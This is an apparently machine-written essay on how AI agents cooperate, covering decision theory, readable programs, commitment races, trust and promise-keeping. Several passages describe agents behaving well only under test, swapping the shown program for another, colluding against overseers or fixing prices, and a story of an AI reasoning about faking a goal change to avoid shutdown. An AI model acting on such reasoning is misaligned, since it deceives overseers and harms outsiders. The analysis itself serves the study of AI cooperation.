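The causal side's best argument is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Suppose a gene caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself did no harm. Refusing a cigarette would then be evidence of not having the gene, but it would not prevent cancer. Likewise, an agent's cooperation would be evidence that its copy cooperated but would not cause the copy to do so, and a friend who could see the copy's choice would advise the agent to defect either way.

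Defenders of evidential theory reply that a smoker who notices the craving already has the bad news, so smoking adds no more. An agent facing a near-copy, by contrast, cannot know its choice before it finishes reasoning, and the copy goes through nearly the same reasoning. The best argument for evidential theory is that two copies that reason evidentially get 3 each, compared with 1 each if they reason causally.

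A causal reasoner can also accept bets that it should expect to lose. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes an agent that may pay $1 to open one of two boxes. A predictor that is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box it expected the agent not to choose. At least one box must contain $3, so a causal reasoner always thinks that some box has at least a 50% chance of holding the money. It therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and pays to open it. But the box it picks holds the money only 25% of the time, so it loses 25 cents on average. Conitzer has also constructed a set of bets that guarantees a loss for evidential reasoners, in a case where the agent forgets having woken before.

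Evidential and causal reasoners revise their beliefs in the same way after acting. Once either has cooperated, it becomes more confident that its copy did too. They differ in how they evaluate their options before acting. An evidential reasoner judges each option by what it would believe about its copy if it chose that option. A causal reasoner judges both options by its current belief, which it revises only after acting. Bayes' rule does not determine which of these probabilities should guide a choice, so two agents with the same evidence, beliefs and preferences can act differently. This is a further reason why rational belief revision cannot guarantee cooperation.

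### What models do when told that they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of these switched between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. In their reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and seldom the common good, so their cooperation looks more like self-interest than a wish to help.

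However, the models hardly checked whether the score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score is noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. A rival could exploit this by inventing a score.

Models also overestimated how similar they were. When the similarity score was based on how often two models gave the same answers to a very hard exam, they nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When each model instead judged the similarity from the other's answers and explanations, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

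Similarity alone makes two agents likely to choose the same action, but that action can be defection. Anthropic observed this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not explain the timing, but each agent may have found the same moment to take advantage of the others without considering that they would find it too. To benefit from being alike, agents have to notice the likeness, expect it to extend to the current choice, and treat it as a reason to cooperate. Two identical causal reasoners meet the first two conditions but not the third, so both defect.

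### Revealing secrets on conditions

Readable programs can also help when agents hide information from each other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists private information among the main explanations for why rational parties fight wars that leave both worse off. Fey and Ramsay's bargaining problem was difficult because a weak agent could pretend to be strong.

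Suppose two agents want a prize worth 10, a strong agent beats a weak one 70% of the time, and fighting lowers each agent's payoff by 1. A fight is worth 6 to the strong agent and 2 to the weak one. If both knew who was strong, they could split the prize 7 to 3 and each be better off by 1. But if the weak agent admits its weakness, the strong agent can demand nearly 8, since the weak one would accept anything above 2.

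DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, let agents attach conditions to what they reveal. An agent's program might work like this:

1. Read the other program, and check that it would reveal its own strength in return and then accept a split that matches the odds.
2. If so, reveal this agent's strength and accept that split.
3. If not, reveal nothing and fight.

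The weak agent can now safely reveal its weakness, because it does so only to a partner already bound to the 7–3 split. It also gains by revealing it, since staying quiet leads to a fight and a payoff of 2 instead of 3. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that under certain conditions such programs let agents reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. The agents still need a way to verify what they reveal, or a weak one could claim to be strong.

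Some prizes cannot be split, like the application that three agents each had orders to convert into a different language. Clifton suggests that once rivals agree on the odds of a fight, they can hold a lottery with the same odds instead. Each keeps the same chance of winning, and neither suffers the damage of a fight.

### Whether the program shown is the one that runs

All these schemes fail if an agent can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can make its program take any action without changing what the other player sees, the equilibria in which players don't randomise have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

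Detection does not have to be perfect, though. A player that secretly swaps in a defecting program gets 4 if its partner doesn't notice and 1 if its partner notices and defects. If d is the chance of detection, the swap yields 4 − 3d on average, so it is unprofitable when the partner detects more than a third of swaps. Testing the program in advance may not reach even that rate, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. The agents could run both programs on a machine they both trust, but they would then depend on its operator, much as they would on an outside enforcer.

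Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much programs learn about each other, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this partly as a danger, because agents assigned to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude against the people relying on them.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' ways of committing may be incompatible. Even full access to a large language model's weights does not make its behaviour easy to predict.

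An agent can be worse off if it is easier to read than its partner. Suppose B can read A's program but A cannot read B's. In the prisoner's dilemma, A cannot make its cooperation depend on B's, so B does best to defect, and A should defect too. A can lose more in a negotiation. If A is programmed to pay up to 100 for something that B would sell for 60, B can read the limit and ask for 99. An agent therefore has reason to show only the part of its program that its partner needs to check, and only if the partner does the same.

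### Races to commit first

An agent can sometimes gain by being readable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. With Clifton's payoffs, each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. An agent could make the same commitment by publishing a program that never gives way.

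Both agents then have a reason to commit before the other does, and if they commit at the same moment, they crash. Let p be the probability that the other agent is committing right now. Committing without looking yields 1 if the other agent is not committing and −10 if it is, for an expected payoff of 1 − 11p. Looking first, and swerving if the other has committed, yields −1 if it has and 0 if it has not, assuming that both swerve if neither commits. The expected payoff is then −p. Committing without looking is therefore better only when p is below 10%, but an agent that sees a reason to hurry is more likely to commit, which raises p for the other.

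Clifton points out that transparency can make dangerous commitments either less or more likely. An agent that watches its rival closely may notice such a commitment in preparation and react in time. But a commitment only influences a rival who can see it, just as a driver in a game of Chicken has no reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it.

In the game of Chicken, an agent could publish a program that drives straight one time in ten against an opponent committed to driving straight, and otherwise swerves. If the opponent gets 1 when only the agent swerves and −10 in a crash, its expected payoff from committing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both swerve. This deters only opponents that read the program before they commit, so the agent still has to publish it early.

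Conitzer describes a slower procedure for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents take turns adding lines to their programs. The first agent adds "with probability 40%, cooperate", and the second adds the same line to its own program. They keep taking turns, and each new line applies only if the earlier lines in that program had no effect. If the second agent refuses to add its first line, the first defects in the remaining 60% of cases. The second then gets at most 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, while continuing could bring it close to the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The first agent risks only 0.4, because it still expects 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. After five lines each, each agent cooperates with a probability of 92%. Before adding a line, each agent has to be sure that the other cannot delete its earlier lines.

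## Trustworthiness from incentives and from disposition

Few agents can show a partner the exact program they will run, so most must give the partner another reason to believe their promises. Penalties, reputation and the prospect of future dealings give an agent an incentive to keep its word. These incentives fail when the agent can gain by cheating undetected. The partner can then rely on the agent only if the agent is disposed to keep its word anyway.

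### Reliance and trust

Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus something more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people react to failure. Someone who relied on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but someone who trusted a friend can feel betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, for Baier, counting on a person to act selfishly is not trust, even if the prediction is right. Katherine Hawley denies that motives make the difference. A designer needs the distinction whichever view is right. Here, relying on an agent means expecting it to do its part because its incentives favor it, and trusting it means expecting this even when they don't.

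Suppose a software agent buys supplies for a client every month, and both want the arrangement to last. One day a supplier sends the agent a rebate of 10 that the client doesn't know about. Will the agent pass it on?

Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, describes trust as "encapsulated interest". If two parties regularly do things for each other, and the first is quite sure that the second values the relationship enough to continue it, the first can trust the second, whose interests now include the first's. This explains why the agent buys good supplies at fair prices, but not why it would hand over the rebate, because keeping it threatens the relationship only if the client finds out. If losing the client would lower the agent's payoff by 500 and the chance of discovery is 1%, keeping the rebate gains the agent 10 and loses it 5 on average. Handing over the rebate gives the agent a higher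 expected payoff only when the chance of discovery is above 2%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection, using the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He serves all of their interests except the one they can't check on. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin accepts that people sometimes trust others because of their moral commitments or character, but thinks this is much rarer than trust based on incentives. That may be true of people, whose characters are hard to know, but it is less clearly true of software agents, because developers can shape their dispositions and test thousands of copies.

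Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, break trust down into several beliefs. An agent delegating a task must believe that the other agent is able to do it, intends to do it, and will persist despite conflicting motives. It must also believe that circumstances will allow the other agent to succeed. The degree of trust is the product of the delegating agent's confidence in each of these beliefs.

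Suppose the client is certain about the circumstances, 99% confident in the agent's ability and 95% confident in its intention. For purchases that the client checks, it is 99% confident that the agent will persist, so its trust is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 93%. For the hidden rebate, its confidence in persistence might be only 50%, which lowers its trust to 47%.

A client could also arrive at 47% because it doubted the agent's ability. Training would help in that case, but it would not make an agent less tempted. Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that a client needs less trust in an agent when the surroundings are safer. For example, if the supplier sends the client a copy of every rebate notice, the client can rely on an agent it hardly trusts.

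They identify what is missing, but the client still needs evidence that the agent will remain trustworthy when nobody is watching. A clean record provides almost none, because an agent that cheats only when it is certain to get away with it has the same record as one that never cheats. By Bayes' rule, the record therefore does not change the relative odds of the two. Better evidence would come from tests that the agent does not recognise as tests, or from knowledge of how it makes decisions.

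### Gauthier's argument

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even a self-interested agent has reason to become trustworthy in this sense. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if doing so gives it the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, although it could gain by exploiting them, and defects against the rest. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) sets out the argument and several objections.

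Suppose an agent chooses its disposition before playing a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 whether it meets its own kind or a constrained maximiser, because neither will cooperate with it. It therefore never gets the 4 that comes from exploiting a cooperator. A constrained maximiser gets 3 against its own kind and 1 against a straightforward maximiser, so it does better on average as long as there are others like it.

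Dispositions are rarely so visible, so Gauthier also considered agents that others can read only in part. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Let m be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and f the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits it. Otherwise both players defect. The average payoffs are

constrained: ½ × (1 + 2m) + ½ × (1 − f) = 1 + m − f/2

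straightforward: ½ × (1 + 3f) + ½ × 1 = 1 + 3f/2.

The constrained disposition does better than exploitation when m, the rate at which its holders recognise each other, is more than twice f, the rate at which exploiters fool them. If m is 60% and f is 20%, holders get an average payoff of 1.5 and exploiters get 1.3. If f is 40% instead, holders average 1.4 and exploiters 1.6.

The required ratio depends on how common the disposition is.

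| Share of constrained maximisers | m must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times f |
| 25% | 3 times f |
| 50% | 2 times f |
| 90% | 1.6 times f |

Choosing a disposition therefore resembles a stag hunt. If recognition is three times as common as deception, an agent does better with constraint when more than a quarter of the population has adopted it, and better without it when the share is smaller.

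One objection that Mintoff discusses is that Gauthier treats the share of constrained maximisers as fixed, although the other agents are choosing their dispositions too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, likewise argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. A developer that releases one new agent into a market full of existing ones is roughly in that position, but if many developers are choosing at once, each has to guess what the others will do.

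Two constrained maximisers may also reach a deadlock. If each cooperates only when it expects the other to cooperate, neither has a basis for predicting what the other will do. Defining a constrained maximiser as an agent that cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested using a property that others can identify independently, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. A software agent's partner could test for this in a trial game, provided the agent behaves there as it would in a real interaction.

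Critics can also accept that the disposition to cooperate is worth having but deny that acting on it is rational, because defecting still yields a payoff 1 higher when the agent has to choose. This is a serious problem for a person who can reconsider. A designer can partly avoid it by building an agent that does not reconsider each time, although an agent that can modify itself might start to reconsider later.

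### Exploiting the harmless and faking the disposition

Gauthier's argument compares only two dispositions, and there may be better ones. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built "moral robots", programs that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that Danielson wrote the robots in Prolog and let them recognise each other's strategies before a single encounter.

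Danielson noticed that Gauthier's agent passes up a safe gain by cooperating with unconditional cooperators, which would cooperate even if it exploited them. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" defects against these partners and cooperates only with those whose cooperation is conditional. These are the payoffs to each row's strategy when all the players recognise each other.

| | Always cooperates | Gauthier's | Danielson's | Always defects |
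|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gauthier's conditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Danielson's reciprocal cooperator | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Danielson's strategy does at least as well as any of the others against every partner. Gauthier called it a "moral monster". Danielson answered that agents who support unconditional cooperators also support the exploiters who live off them, much as a farmer who tolerates rabbits feeds the foxes. Philipps objects that the same reasoning would justify driving vulnerable people out of a society to deprive their attackers of victims.

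A record of cooperation may also mean little when an agent follows this strategy. In Philipps's example, a reciprocally cooperative merchant charges a fair price only to customers who bargain. Such an agent can deal honestly with every partner able to protect itself and still cheat those who can't.

An encyclopedia article, also titled *Artificial Morality*, notes that Danielson expected ethics to solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists consider impossible, and that Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms have since expected less of it. Danielson's programs escaped the usual result because they could read each other, so whether his solution applies to real agents depends on whether they can do the same.

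If agents can't tell who is really disposed to cooperate, it is better to appear so than to be so. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers who recognise each other 60% of the time, and exploiters learn to fool them just as often. The exploiters then get an average payoff of 1.9, and the constrained maximisers get 1.3. The reply is that agents are harder to imitate when others can inspect their workings. In this example, exploiters do worse than constrained maximisers once partners detect more than 70% of the fakes, because exploiters then fool them less than half as often as constrained maximisers recognise each other.

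Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, apply similar reasoning to an AI that can rewrite its own goals. In their story, an AI that cares only about making paperclips learns that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to respect their welfare, but it foresees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would foresee this too. It also considers faking a change of goals, but judges that they would probably catch it. It therefore changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. This serves its old goals, since it will make more paperclips than if they had switched it off.

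This works only if others can at least partly observe the AI's goals and are powerful enough for their reaction to matter. An AI far more powerful than every other agent has no such reason to change. Even after a real change, the AI in the story worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism for switching back.

### Would an advanced AI keep a promise?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people should refuse a bargain in which they let an AI grow into a superintelligence and it promises them a share of the resources it will then control.

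Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the AI to value promises for their own sake. On the standard explanation, people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because evolution could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a habit of working out when reputation is at stake. Gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its parameters in small steps, is unlikely to produce the same distaste. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promises, since nobody could punish a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, which in effect made it the last round of the game.

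Even if an AI could bind itself, people could not tell whether it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to a buyer who cannot judge used cars. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only when more than 80% of the cars on offer work. A dealer who can spot an ignorant buyer will bring out the broken ones. The same dealer may be honest with mechanics, and so resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligences able to read each other's reasoning could make reliable deals, but people would be in the ignorant buyer's position.

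Others hold that law and trade can give AIs with very different goals good reasons to cooperate. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability that stole metal would risk being deactivated, which would stop it from making more paperclips. If it could own property and sign contracts, it could earn money and buy the metal instead. On this view, giving AIs some legal rights makes honesty the better strategy for most of them, though not for one whose goal is theft itself.

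The two sides disagree most about power. The argument from law assumes that other agents can always jointly penalize any one AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider a time when one AI is too powerful for that. Suppose an AI has promised to hand over 10 units of resources and would lose 50 if it broke the promise and others penalized it. It does better by keeping the promise when the chance of a penalty is above 20%. As the AI grows more powerful, that chance can fall below 20%, so it would do better by breaking the promise even though its goals haven't changed.

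Defenders and critics of the legal approach also disagree about secrecy. The approach depends on violations being risky, but critics expect capable AIs to look for violations that nobody will trace to them, whatever the law prohibits. Defenders reply that societies change their rules when a form of cheating starts to spread. That reply is reasonable for small frauds that people can survive and study, but much weaker for a single act that leaves nobody able to change the rules.

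People also disagree about where promise-keeping comes from. AIs might learn it if humans learned it mainly to solve coordination problems that AIs also face, but they might not if it depends on instincts that evolution happened to produce. The evidence from present models is mixed. In Anthropic's conflict over one application, some agents gave up the server after losing a contest they had agreed to hold. But in the catering experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol often withheld its last payment once it had the goods. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals. They expect that a superintelligence would not, and experiments on present models cannot settle that prediction.

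The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Law and trade can make an AI reliable while others can detect and punish its breaches. They cannot ensure that it will keep a promise that falls due after it has become powerful enough to escape these constraints. To rely on such a promise, people would need to verify the AI's disposition in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares's case against such a bargain is strong as long as people cannot do this, but it does not apply to ordinary contracts with agents that still depend on their partners.

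### What to build into an agent

A designer who wants an agent that others can trust, not just rely on, has to choose what the agent values. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents ethical systems as rewards for learning agents. Some rewards depend on consequences and others on whether the agent followed a norm.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares about the total payoff always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever its partner does. A defector can therefore exploit it every time. Suppose instead that the agent loses 2 in utility whenever it defects against a cooperator. It then gets 2 from defecting against a cooperator and 1 from defecting against a defector, while cooperating gets it 3 and 0 respectively. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which the agent cooperates if it thinks its partner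 is more likely than not to cooperate.

A designer could instead give the agent an honesty norm without any general duty to help. Suppose the agent loses 2 in utility for breaking its word. Once it has promised to cooperate, cooperating gives it 1 more than defecting whatever its partner does, just as under a contract with a penalty of 2. Unlike the contract, the norm applies even when no enforcer is watching. The norm must cover keeping promises as well as sincerity, because an agent that meant its promise and later changed its mind did not lie.

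The table compares four designs in a single prisoner's dilemma, assuming that each design works as intended and that the enforced rules cover promises.

| Design | Partner asks for cooperation; no promises | Both have promised | Both have promised; nobody can detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the total payoff | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Keeps its word but owes no help | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
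| Helps anyone who asks | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Self-interested under enforced rules | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

Full helpfulness gives the same results here as caring about the total, but it is easier to abuse. An agent that helps anyone who asks will help a stranger whose request harms everybody else, while an agent that cares about the total will refuse.

Caring about others is not enough by itself either. In Conitzer's example, two agents each supply half of a service. When they can choose any of eleven quality levels from 0 to 100, they reduce each other's payoffs from 111 to 11. Agents can also do badly because they all act alike. In one of Anthropic's runs, agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

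The honesty norm is the most attractive basis for dealings between agents with different owners. It leaves each agent free to refuse a bad deal and gives others some reason to trust its agreements when nobody can check them. Enforced rules are still useful as a second safeguard, in case training has not instilled the norm as firmly as the developer believes. Even an agent that keeps its word can withhold information or mislead with true statements.

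Honesty can also be unprofitable for the owner. When Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues forbade models from being the first to break a contract, breaches became much rarer but the models' profits fell. An owner therefore has a reason to leave this rule out unless other agents can recognise and reward it, which is Gauthier's condition.

### Trustworthy to whom

Agents that keep their agreements with each other may do so at the expense of others. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round,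 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic reports that this continued after every direct channel was removed. The agents watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. This result is harder to interpret than the explicit agreement, because competing sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price. That competitive price would be close to 10, but Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

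The incentives are those of any repeated dilemma. Suppose buyers will take 100 units per round at any price up to 20. If n sellers all charge 20, they share a profit of 1,000. One that undercuts the others by a penny gets nearly the whole 1,000 once, and then nothing if they respond by cutting the price to 10 for good. Keeping the price high is the better choice when

(1,000 / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

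where δ is the chance of another round. With three sellers, δ has to be at least 67%, and with eight at least 87.5%. More sellers make collusion harder to sustain, and a public board makes it easier, because everyone sees a price cut at once.

For the sellers, this is full cooperation, since each prefers the shared high price to a price war. The buyers pay an extra 1,000 in every round. A disposition to keep agreements can leave the buyers even worse off. In a known last round, straightforward maximisers would undercut each other, but constrained maximisers who recognised each other would keep to the agreed price. Making the agents more helpful to their users would not protect the buyers, because the users profit from the high price.

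A designer can limit an agent's disposition to keep its word, so that it does not cover agreements that work by harming outsiders. Enforcers can likewise refuse to uphold agreements on prices. Honesty helps more than loyalty here, because an agent that is honest with everyone would admit to a price agreement if a buyer or regulator asked. But sellers that match each other's prices on a public board may have no agreement to admit to. A marketplace could show prices to buyers and hide them from rival sellers, so that a seller could cut its price without the others responding at once. The marketplace would then have to stop sellers from posing as buyers.
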